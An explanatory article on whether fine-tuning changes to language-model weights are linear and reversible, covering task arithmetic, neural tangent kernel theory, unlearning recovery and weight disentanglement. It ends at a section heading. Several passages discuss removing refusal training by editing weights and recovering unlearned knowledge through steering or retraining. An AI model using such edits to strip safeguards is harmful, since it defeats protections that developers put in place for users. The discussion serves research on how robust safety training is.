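# Whether fine-tuning effects in language models are linear and reversible in weights

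## What "linear" and "reversible" mean for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to new data or new behaviour. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, improve a model at mathematics or programming, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some researchers think this change amounts to a nearly straight move through the space of possible weights, or to nearly the same shift in the model's internal state for every prompt. If so, simple arithmetic could strengthen a trained behaviour, transfer it to another model or remove it. For safety training, removal is the most important of these possibilities, because anyone with a copy of the weights can edit them.

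"Linear" refers to several different, easily confused claims in this literature. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trace a family of methods for editing weights and internal states to the assumption that a learned behaviour corresponds to a single linear direction. Their experiments support this assumption only locally.

### Weights, activations and the stages of training

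A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its weights are numbers stored in large tables called matrices. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by weight matrices and apply some nonlinear operations. The lists computed along the way are called activations. They vary with the prompt, while the weights stay the same during use.

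In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge text collection, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The resulting base model continues text without treating it as a request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers Paris.

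Lambert sorts the training that follows into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, while limiting how far it departs from a reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a rule can verify as correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts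 for RLVR.

Fine-tuning at first used far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT, an early assistant model, took 4.9 units of computation for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. Fine-tuning therefore took under 2 per cent as much computation as pre-training, which gives some reason to expect that it changed the weights only slightly. But the amount of computation doesn't determine how far the weights move, and Lambert notes that fine-tuning's share has since grown fast, especially in reinforcement learning.

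### Vectors, directions and rank

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The vector (3, 4) can stand for an arrow that goes three units right and four up; its length is 5. The vector (6, 8) has the same direction and is twice as long. All of a model's weights, listed together, form a vector with perhaps billions of entries. A model is therefore a point in "weight space", and fine-tuning moves it to another point. The weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning.

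Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), 24/25 or 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine near 0, so even a moderate value can be meaningful. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took a single training step on a small Qwen model and found that the average change in activations had a cosine of about 0.58, at best, with a vector they had built separately from true and false statements. That is far above chance, but the two directions are still about 55 degrees apart.

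A matrix turns one vector into another, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1) triples horizontal vectors and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth of their length, so its singular values are 3 and 0.1. Its rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is 2, even though one value is 30 times the other. A little noise in every entry is enough to push a matrix's rank to its maximum. Stable rank is less sensitive to small singular values because it is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm) divided by the largest squared one. Here it is 9.01/9, or about 1.001, so for practical purposes the matrix acts along one direction.

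The number of entries a weight change alters does not determine its rank. A change with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) alters all four entries of a 2×2 matrix but has rank 1, while a change with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) alters only two entries but has rank 2. Real training can resemble the second case. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found updates that changed few weights yet had full rank.

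Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a change of small, chosen rank for each matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 change needs 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million for an unrestricted change. Because the low rank is a design choice, LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough for a task, but not what rank training would have produced without the restriction.

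### A model with two weights

A model with two weights and one output, f = w1·w2, shows most of the ways the word "linear" can mislead. At w1 = 1 and w2 = 1, f is 1, and raising either weight alone by t raises f by t. The first-order approximation, which predicts the output from the slope at the starting weights, therefore gives a change of 2t when both weights rise by t. The exact change is (1 + t)² − 1 = 2t + t².

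| Both weights move by | New output | Actual change | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.21 | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| −0.1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| +1 | 4 | +3 | +2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The weights move along the same straight line in every row, but by different distances. The t² term, which comes from curvature, is 5 per cent of the prediction for the small move and half of it for the large one.

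An experimenter can separate the two parts without knowing the formula by taking equal steps forwards and backwards. Half the difference between the two changes gives the linear part, and half their sum gives the curvature. These are 0.20 and 0.01 for the small move, and 2 and 1 for the large one. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko ran this test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, using random perturbations. The linear part dominated at a scale of around 0.0001 per weight, and curvature dominated above that. The results also varied by task, and on ARC-Easy, a science question benchmark, curvature dominated at every scale they tried.

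*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) tested the first-order prediction on 100 factual statements. For each one, the researchers shifted the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B in the direction that raises the correct answer's score fastest, then compared the actual rise with the predicted one. With a step of length 0.01, the actual changes were about 89 per cent of the predicted ones, with an R² of 0.98. With a step of 0.1, they were about 21 per cent, and R² fell to 0.19. So in a real model the approximation works over a range of step lengths, then fails fairly abruptly. These were single steps in one layer, so they don't show whether a complete fine-tuning run stays in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little relative to the curvature that the first-order approximation remains accurate. The theory of fine-tuning addresses that question.

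### Five claims that share a name

Researchers who call fine-tuning linear may mean any of the following.

- Proportional outputs: the model's outputs change in proportion to the weight change, so half the weight difference has half the effect.
- A straight path: during training the weights move along a line from start to finish.
- Low rank: in each matrix, the weight difference has only a few independent directions.
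- A shared shift: fine-tuning moves the activations by the same vector on every prompt.
- A small removing edit: taking out a few directions, or a short vector, removes the behaviour and leaves the rest of the model alone.

A model's outputs can change in proportion to the change in its weights even when every other property on the list fails. One example is a model that only multiplies the prompt, a vector of two numbers, by a 2-by-2 matrix. Its outputs change in exact proportion to any change in the matrix. If training adds 0.1 to each of the two diagonal entries, the change has full rank. It shifts the output for the prompt (1, 0) by (0.1, 0) and the output for the prompt (0, 1) by (0, 0.1), and these shifts are perpendicular. Training may have adjusted one entry first and then the other, in which case its path has a right-angled corner. An edit that removes a single direction leaves half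 of the change in place.

Even a proportional effect can be hard to edit in isolation, because one weight change affects many outputs. Chang and colleagues compared the direction in weight space that raises the score of a fact with the direction that raises the same answer after a negated prompt ("The capital of France is not ..."). In Qwen3-4B, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.85. To first order, a change that makes "Paris" more likely after the plain prompt usually also makes it more likely after the negated one, and subtracting that change makes it less likely after both.

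The two-weight model shows that a straight path does not make outputs proportional. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a layer inside a network in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. Suppose the layer's weights W and its input x both change at a steady rate during training. After t steps the layer's output is (W₀ + ΔW·t)(x₀ + Δx·t), which contains the term ΔW·Δx·t². This is the same product as in the two-weight model, with an activation from earlier layers in place of one weight. In the RLVR run they examined, the squared term was very small, and most of the change in the layer's output came from its changed input. This is an empirical finding about those models, and the straight path did not guarantee it. A straight path also does not limit the rank of the weight change, since the diagonal change above could have grown steadily from zero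 to 0.1.

Low rank limits only the directions in which a layer's output can move. A change of rank 1 moves the output along one line, by an amount that depends on the prompt. If the change is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the output moves right for the prompt (1, 0), left by the same distance for (−1, 0), and not at all for (0, 1). A low-rank change can still be large. Each weight in the two-weight model is a 1-by-1 matrix, so its change cannot have a rank above 1, yet the prediction still failed for the large move. The path that the weights take during training may also bend. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made small models lose a skill and then retrained them briefly to restore it. With LoRA, the first ten retraining steps spanned a space that held about 77 per cent of the whole recovery move, so the path used few dimensions. But in a toy model trained from scratch, the set of directions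 most useful for the task changed during training, and after 100 steps its overlap with the original set had fallen from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17.

A fine-tuning effect is easiest to remove when it is the same shift on every prompt. If fine-tuning added the same vector d to one layer's activations on every prompt and left the later layers unchanged, subtracting d at that layer would restore the old outputs. Even then, the change in outputs need not be proportional to the size of the shift. Many networks contain an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If an activation starts at −1, adding 1 leaves the operation's result at 0, while adding 2 raises it to 1.

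There is also no general reason to expect the activation shift (the change in activations on the same text) to be shared across prompts. To first order, it equals the weight difference multiplied by a matrix of slopes that depend on the prompt. Testing only similar prompts can hide this dependence. The diagonal change described above shifts every prompt close to (1, 1) by about (0.1, 0.1), so someone who tried only those prompts would report a shared shift.

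Averaging can also hide how much the effect of fine-tuning varies between prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run each text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, subtract the activations, and average the differences over prompts. The average can serve as a steering vector, a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to activations to change behaviour. But an average exists even when the individual shifts point in different directions. For example, shifts of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and their mean is (1, 0). For DPO, *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of training as one fixed vector added to the old activations, but notes that the algebra of DPO does not by itself supply a common vector, because the tokens being compared differ between examples.

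Removing a behaviour with a small edit is weak evidence for the other four claims. The behaviour may depend on changes in many layers that work in sequence, and interrupting the sequence at one point can stop it.

### Two senses of "reversible"

Behavioural reversal is a return to earlier behaviour, while weight reversal is a return of the weights to their earlier values, either entirely or along a chosen direction. Restoring all the weights also restores the behaviour, but the earlier behaviour can return while the weights stay unchanged or take new values.

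Studies of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, show why a claim that fine-tuning is reversible needs to state what the person reversing it has available. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some removed knowledge by adjusting activations with steering vectors, without retraining the unlearned model. The experimenters tuned the strength of the vectors on the same questions the model was supposed to have forgotten, so the result is an upper bound on what the method recovers. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) restored models' performance by retraining them on as little as 10 per cent of the forgotten data. With one unlearning method, retraining only on unrelated data or on part of the data the model was meant to keep did not bring the knowledge back.

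One reason behaviour can return easily is that training may suppress it long before removing the internal representations behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The share of generated structure that used the dropped rules soon fell from about half to nearly zero. The models' internal representations of those rules stayed almost intact and began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

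Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested whether recovery retraces the earlier weight change. They measured the parallel fraction, which is the length of the part of the recovery move that lies along the line of the original change, divided by the length of the whole move. If unlearning moved two weights by (3, 0) and later training moved them by (−2, 2), the parallel part would have length 2 and the whole move about 2.83, so the fraction would be 0.71. In their two-layer networks, trained on logical formulas, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, even when the recovery data left out the erased part of the formula. The fraction doesn't depend on distance, so a move of (−0.1, 0) would score 1 although it undoes only a thirtieth of the change. It doesn't depend on sign either, so moving further from the original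 weights along the same line would also score 1. Results from networks this small also don't establish what happens in a language model.

Subtracting the whole weight difference from the fine-tuned weights restores the old model by definition, even if the training path was curved and its effects are entangled, so this kind of reversal needs no experiment. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector" for a weight difference that someone adds to or subtracts from a model, and multiplies it by a scaling coefficient. Adding the task vector to the old model with a coefficient of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, also by definition.

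The evidence comes from scaling the weight difference by other coefficients. Suppose fine-tuning takes the two-weight model from (1, 1) to (2, 2), so that f rises by 3. Subtracting half the weight difference from the fine-tuned model gives weights of (1.5, 1.5) and an f of 2.25, which keeps 42 per cent of the effect rather than half. Subtracting the full difference from the old model, to try to produce the opposite behaviour, gives weights of (0, 0) and lowers f by 1 rather than 3.

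The other open cases are those in which the old weights are unavailable. A developer may publish only the finished model, so an editor must estimate the direction of the change from another model or from activations. The model may also have been trained further. Suppose a second round raises w2 by 1, from (2, 2) to (2, 3), and f from 4 to 6. Subtracting the first round's weight difference now gives (1, 2), weights the model never had, with f = 2. The second round therefore adds only 1 to the output of the restored original, compared with the 2 it added to the output of the fine-tuned model.

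## Theory: when outputs change in proportion to the weights

Calculus guarantees that the outputs of any smooth model respond in proportion to very small changes in its weights. The question for theories of fine-tuning is whether the changes made by training are small enough for this to hold.

### The first-order expansion

Write θ₀ for the starting weights, Δ for the weight difference and f(x; θ) for one output on the prompt x, such as the score of the token "Paris". The first-order expansion is

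f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

The first term on the right is the old output. The gradient, ∇f(x; θ₀), is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the slope of the output when only that weight changes. The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding the results. In the two-weight model, the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), so a move of (t, t) gives the prediction of 2t used earlier.

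The expansion leaves out curvature, which produces the extra t² in the two-weight model. It is linear only in the weights. A "linearised model" uses the right-hand side of the expansion as a model in its own right, and it is still a nonlinear function of the text because the slopes depend on the prompt in a way as complicated as the network itself.

Activations obey the same formula. If h(x; θ) is the list of activations at some layer, each entry has its own gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix J(x), the Jacobian. Then

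h(x; θ₀ + Δ) − h(x; θ₀) ≈ J(x)Δ

The left side is the activation shift. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses this kind of expansion for a change to a single weight matrix. When earlier layers change too, the output of a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix W shifts by ΔW·a + W·Δa to first order, where Δa is the change in input caused by those earlier layers. This approximation omits the product ΔW·Δa, the squared term that Wang and colleagues found to be very small in an RLVR run.

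### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose training takes one gradient-descent step on an example x′. Let χ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on that example, which is negative when the output ought to rise. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is χ∇f(x′; θ₀). A step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by Δ = −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀). Putting this into the expansion gives

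f(x; θ₀ + Δ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the output on another. The same substitution gives an activation shift of −ηχ J(x)∇f(x′; θ₀), so the shift on x depends on both x and the training prompt x′.

The kernel can change as the weights change. Suppose the two-weight model takes a number x as its prompt and outputs w1·w2·x. At weights (1, 1), the gradient is (x, x) and K(x, x′) is 2xx′. A training step on the prompt 1 that raises the output on that prompt by 0.1 also raises the output on the prompt 3 by about 0.3. At weights (2, 2), the gradient is (2x, 2x) and K(x, x′) is 8xx′. The kernel is four times as large, so a prediction made with the original kernel would badly understate the effect of further training.

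In the lazy regime, the gradients, and therefore the kernel, hardly change during training. The final output is then the old output plus a weighted sum of K(x, x′) over the training examples, and a regression can find the coefficients of that sum without training the network. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights behave this way. Roughly, such a network has so many weights that each needs to move only a little.

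A pre-trained language model has finite width, and its starting weights are far from random. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) addresses the non-random starting weights by proving that the kernel stays stable for networks that include pre-trained transformer decoders, but the proof still requires the network to be wide enough.

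### An early test on 14 language tasks

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which fine-tuning a pre-trained model shows "kernel behaviour", meaning that the change in output at each step matches its first-order approximation in the weights, and that the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. The theorem, which applies in the limit of infinite width, requires the network to remain trainable and its output to stay bounded as width grows. It also requires the task to be "natural", meaning that χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, approaches zero on every example before any fine-tuning, so a sufficiently wide pre-trained model must already solve the task.

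Prompts can help to meet this condition. An experimenter can follow a film review with "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible", instead of attaching a new classifier to the model. This turns the task into the kind of fill-in-the-blank problem used in pre-training. It is less clear that training a base model to refuse harmful requests meets the condition, because the base model doesn't already refuse them reliably.

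The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights that fills in missing words, and mainly 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 of the 14 tasks, regression with the kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per label, ordinary gradient descent scored 89.0 per cent on SST-2, a sentiment task, and kernel regression scored 88.3. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, gradient descent scored 80.3 and kernel regression 56.0. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which Malladi and colleagues suggest gave the model too little information.

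The news classification task AG News shows why the two counts differ. Kernel regression did well on it, but fine-tuning with Adam, a widely used optimiser, didn't show kernel behaviour, probably because the best-scoring run used a large learning rate. So a task can have a good linear solution that ordinary training doesn't reach.

Malladi and colleagues also used a lenient criterion for linearity, counting a run as linear if the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They chose this threshold by hand. Their kernel for Adam covers only the early stage of training, and Littwin and Yang found in concurrent work that no kernel describes Adam training in general when batches are large. A further theorem establishes that when full fine-tuning by gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA does too, provided the rank is large enough.

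### Holding the weights near their start

Another way to get linear behaviour is to stop the weights from moving far. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance from the starting weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. They assume a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent. They also assume that, within some radius r of the start, the outputs change no faster than a rate L as the weights move, and the gradients no faster than a rate M. If E is the pre-trained model's initial error, then after training time t

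‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

The right side never exceeds 2LE/λ, so doubling the penalty halves this limit. Without a penalty, the bound is 2LEt, which grows as training continues. If λ is at least 2LE/r, the weights never leave the region where the assumptions hold.

The main theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models:

gap ≤ 2L²E(4ME/λ + 1) × (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

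A stronger penalty shrinks the term with M, which comes from curvature, but the 1 beside it remains however large λ is. In the proof, the linearised model trains without the penalty, so a strong penalty restricts the nonlinear model while the linearised one keeps learning. The bound also keeps growing with t, so it can guarantee a close match for a limited time but not at the end of an arbitrarily long run.

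Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA. The tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying sentiment (SST-2). Some of their results follow.

| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap from linearised model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 |
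| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

A penalty of 10 brought the models closer to their linearised versions with almost no loss of accuracy, but the match was still loose. On SST-2, this penalty cut the distance moved by 87 per cent but the output gap by only about 17 per cent, and a weak penalty of 0.1 made the gap larger than it was with no penalty.

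The check of the smoothness assumption also doesn't match the theorem. The theorem limits how fast outputs change as the weights move, but the check measured how much outputs differ between pairs of inputs, at weights sampled near the start. The experiments on two small text generators, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, tested whether the kernel before training could predict which datasets the model would do well on, and didn't measure the gap. The paper's title is broader than its theorems support, because the appendix restricts the linearity result to fine-tuning with the explicit penalty and leaves ordinary fine-tuning to future work.

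The expansion can be accurate for larger models too. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use it to estimate how each training task affects performance on another without retraining the model every time. They report relative errors of about 1 per cent or less in most of their settings, with language models of up to 34 billion weights, and 2.4 per cent on modular arithmetic. But these error rates hold for weight changes of a particular size, and Chang and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B showed that accuracy can fall quickly as the change gets larger.

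### Weight disentanglement

If a model's outputs change linearly with its weights, adding two weight differences adds their effects. Wortsman and colleagues suggested that this is why arithmetic on weight differences works. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this explanation, rejected it and proposed a different property, weight disentanglement.

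Suppose two tasks have separate sets of inputs and weight differences τ₁ and τ₂, and we add α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ to the starting weights. The model is disentangled if its output is what α₁τ₁ alone would give on the first task's inputs, what α₂τ₂ alone would give on the second task's inputs, and the original output on all other inputs.

Linearity doesn't determine whether training on one task affects another. Suppose a model outputs w1² on pictures of cars and w2² on handwritten digits, and training on each task changes only the corresponding weight. The two changes never interfere, although neither output is proportional to its weight. A model that outputs w1 + w2 on every input is linear, but any change meant for cars also affects digits, unless the changes to w1 and w2 cancel out.

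For a linearised model, the kernel determines how much tasks interfere. Gradient descent on the first task changes the weights by a weighted sum of the gradients on that task's examples x′. This changes the output on an input x from the second task by a weighted sum of the values K(x, x′), which is zero if the kernel between the tasks is zero. Chang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the gradients for a fact and its negated version, which is this kernel after rescaling both gradients to length 1.

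Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks, including recognizing car models, satellite photographs and traffic signs. They fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, then inserted the resulting weight difference into the first-order expansion. Accuracy on the individual tasks fell substantially at all three model sizes, whereas it would have changed little if fine-tuning had been linear.

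Arithmetic might still use only the linear part of the change, even if single tasks need the rest. So they repeated the substitution with sums and subtractions of weight differences. They also trained linearised models directly, which lets the optimiser find the best weights for the linear approximation. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest and largest of the three versions of CLIP. In the subtraction test, each edited model had to keep about 95 per cent of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image dataset. A lower score on the subtracted task means more thorough forgetting.

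| Model | All eight tasks after addition, small / large (%) | Subtracted task, small / large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no edit | 48.4 / 64.4 | 48.4 / 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 / 85.1 | 24.0 / 18.0 |
| Same weight differences in the linear expansion | 57.1 / 75.2 | 14.8 / 12.1 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5 / 88.5 | 10.9 / 7.9 |

Removing the nonlinear part lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in the small model's addition test, so ordinary arithmetic also depends on that part. Yet subtracting a task caused more forgetting in the linear expansion. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute both results to stronger disentanglement, meaning that linearised models keep tasks further apart, but these models lose accuracy on each task unless the training itself is linearised. In ordinary CLIP, interference between tasks was small near the starting weights and grew once the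 coefficients exceeded 1.

Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers fine-tuned small image models from random weights, the models averaged 48.5 per cent accuracy on their individual tasks. Adding the weight differences together produced a model with 5.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as before any training.

These results settle the question for CLIP under that training set-up, and they show that successful arithmetic is poor evidence of linear fine-tuning. They are consistent with the kernel behaviour in RoBERTa, a different model that was fine-tuned on a few dozen examples and judged by a looser test.

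### A proof for a nonlinear transformer

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves, without assuming linearity, that weight arithmetic can work. The proof covers only a very simple model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on yes-or-no tasks. In each task, some tokens carry a pattern μ, some carry its opposite −μ, and the rest are irrelevant. The correct label depends on whether μ or −μ appears more often.

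Let α be the cosine similarity between the patterns of two tasks. It is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model adds the first task's full weight difference and λ times the second's. With enough training examples per step and enough steps, the edit works for λ in the following ranges, where β is a small error term.

- To perform both tasks, α must be zero or positive, and λ at least 1 − α + β. Two tasks with α = 0.5 therefore need only a little over half of the second weight difference.
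- To forget the second task and keep the first, λ can be zero or negative if the tasks are unrelated. Contradictory tasks require a negative λ within a limited range.
- For aligned tasks, forgetting works only if the alignment is not too strong and λ stays between zero and a small positive limit. Here the method adds little or none of the second weight difference, and subtracts nothing.

The error on the first task can grow in proportion to the size of λ, so extreme values of λ are risky even when the direction is right. The weight difference is close to rank 1 because each task has a single pattern. Li and colleagues expect the necessary rank to rise with the number of patterns in a task.

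They checked the predictions on an image model that classified coloured digits as odd or even, varying how colour related to the answer. For contradictory tasks, subtraction cut accuracy on the second task to 5 per cent and left accuracy on the first at 94 per cent. For aligned tasks, no coefficient they tried removed the second task while preserving the first. They also report that an unlearning test on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, supported the predictions.

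The proof explains real models only to a limited extent because it assumes that the "pre-trained" weights are small random numbers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that arithmetic failed in practice when models started from weights of this kind. The result about overlap most plausibly carries over to real models. If a model's refusals depend on many of the same internal mechanisms as its other behaviour, subtracting the weight difference for refusal is likely to damage both.

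### Training an ordinary model to behave linearly

Linearised models suit task arithmetic, but they take roughly twice as much compute to run. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) instead train an ordinary model to imitate a linearised one. Both models start from the same weights and learn the task together. At each step, the method picks a random fraction between 0.5 and 1, scales each model's change from the starting weights by that fraction, and trains the ordinary model to bring its last hidden activations closer to the linearised model's. The ordinary model thus learns to respond predictably along the line from its old weights to its new ones.

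The method also uses the formula for activation shifts. It penalises an approximation of the average squared length of J(x)Δ over a large reference dataset. This discourages weight changes that would disturb the activations on inputs unrelated to the task.

On the eight image tasks with the small CLIP model, adding all the weight differences gave 32.0 per cent accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, or 73.5 with the best coefficient. The new method reached 88.3 per cent with or without the best coefficient. On six language tasks with T5-base, the plain sum scored 42.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.3 with the new method. Subtraction improved too, but the best fully linearised methods still forgot more. Training took three times as long and used twice the memory.

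When Sommariva and colleagues applied the two parts separately, the penalty on unrelated inputs came closest to matching the full method. Keeping tasks apart therefore mattered more than linearity, which fits the earlier findings on CLIP.

A preliminary test on a small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, used DPO to train one version for helpfulness and another for how wordy its answers are. Combining the two weight differences gave nearly the same trade-off in reward scores as linearised DPO and better preference accuracy than combining ordinary DPO models. Both comparisons suggest that a developer who wants composable weight differences has to train for them.

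### From sufficient conditions to a production model

The theorems in this field show that enough width, a strong enough penalty or simple enough tasks are sufficient for the outputs or the weight arithmetic to behave as predicted. A model that fails those conditions may still behave linearly. It is hard to show that a production model meets them, because someone would have to bound its curvature throughout the region that training crossed, and sampling a few directions cannot do that. Developers also train models in several stages, using losses and optimisers that most of the proofs do not cover.

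A direct test is more practical. Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can insert their difference into the first-order expansion, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did, and compare the predictions with the fine-tuned model's outputs. The result would apply only to that model and the prompts tested. For safety training, the tester would also need to measure the effect on harmless requests, since a perfectly proportional change can still affect responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

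## Experiments that add, subtract and blend weight differences

Researchers usually multiply a weight difference by a coefficient, add it to a model and measure how the model behaves. This takes no training, and it works surprisingly often for a nonlinear network. Few experiments with weight differences compare the model with its first-order expansion. How much the usual method reveals about linearity depends on how many coefficients researchers try and what they measure.

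### Task arithmetic

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues defined three operations on task vectors. Applying a task vector τ to a model with weights θ gives a model with weights θ + λτ, where λ is a scaling coefficient. Negation uses −τ instead of τ to weaken a behaviour. Addition uses the sum of several task vectors to give one model several skills. Analogy builds a missing task vector from three others. For example, to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews without labelled Amazon data, they took the task vector for Yelp sentiment, added the vector from training on raw Amazon text and subtracted the vector from training on raw Yelp text.

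Their main language experiment used negation to make GPT-2 Large produce less toxic text. They fine-tuned the model on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, the task vector, from the original model. They generated 1,000 texts from each model with the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

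| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Original minus the task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Original plus a random vector of equal length | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. Subtraction also did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The loss of fluency, half a point of perplexity, partly reflects how the researchers chose λ. They tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and reported results for the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The toxic share fell less in smaller models, from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

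Subtracting the toxic vector moves the original model in the opposite direction from the toxic fine-tuning, to weights that no training run produced. This doesn't reverse any fine-tuning, because the original model never had the toxic training. Adding the vector raised the share of toxic outputs by 52 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 4. This difference isn't evidence that the effect is nonlinear, because the share can't fall below zero.

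Ilharco and colleagues found that, across image tasks, the less a model gained from fine-tuning on a task, the less accuracy it lost when they subtracted the task vector. They conclude that negation works poorly on behaviour a model already shows strongly before fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, giving more refusal training to a chat model that already refuses reliably might produce a poor vector for removing its refusals.

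Addition worked well for pairs of tasks. Models that combined two image tasks kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. Models that combined all eight tasks kept 91.2 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for one model trained on all eight. Pairs of T5 language models that other people had fine-tuned and published kept 96.7 per cent. Analogies brought smaller gains. On Amazon reviews, a T5-base model trained only on Yelp sentiment scored 90.8 per cent, a model built by analogy scored 92.7, and a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews scored 93.2.

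### What a tuned coefficient leaves open

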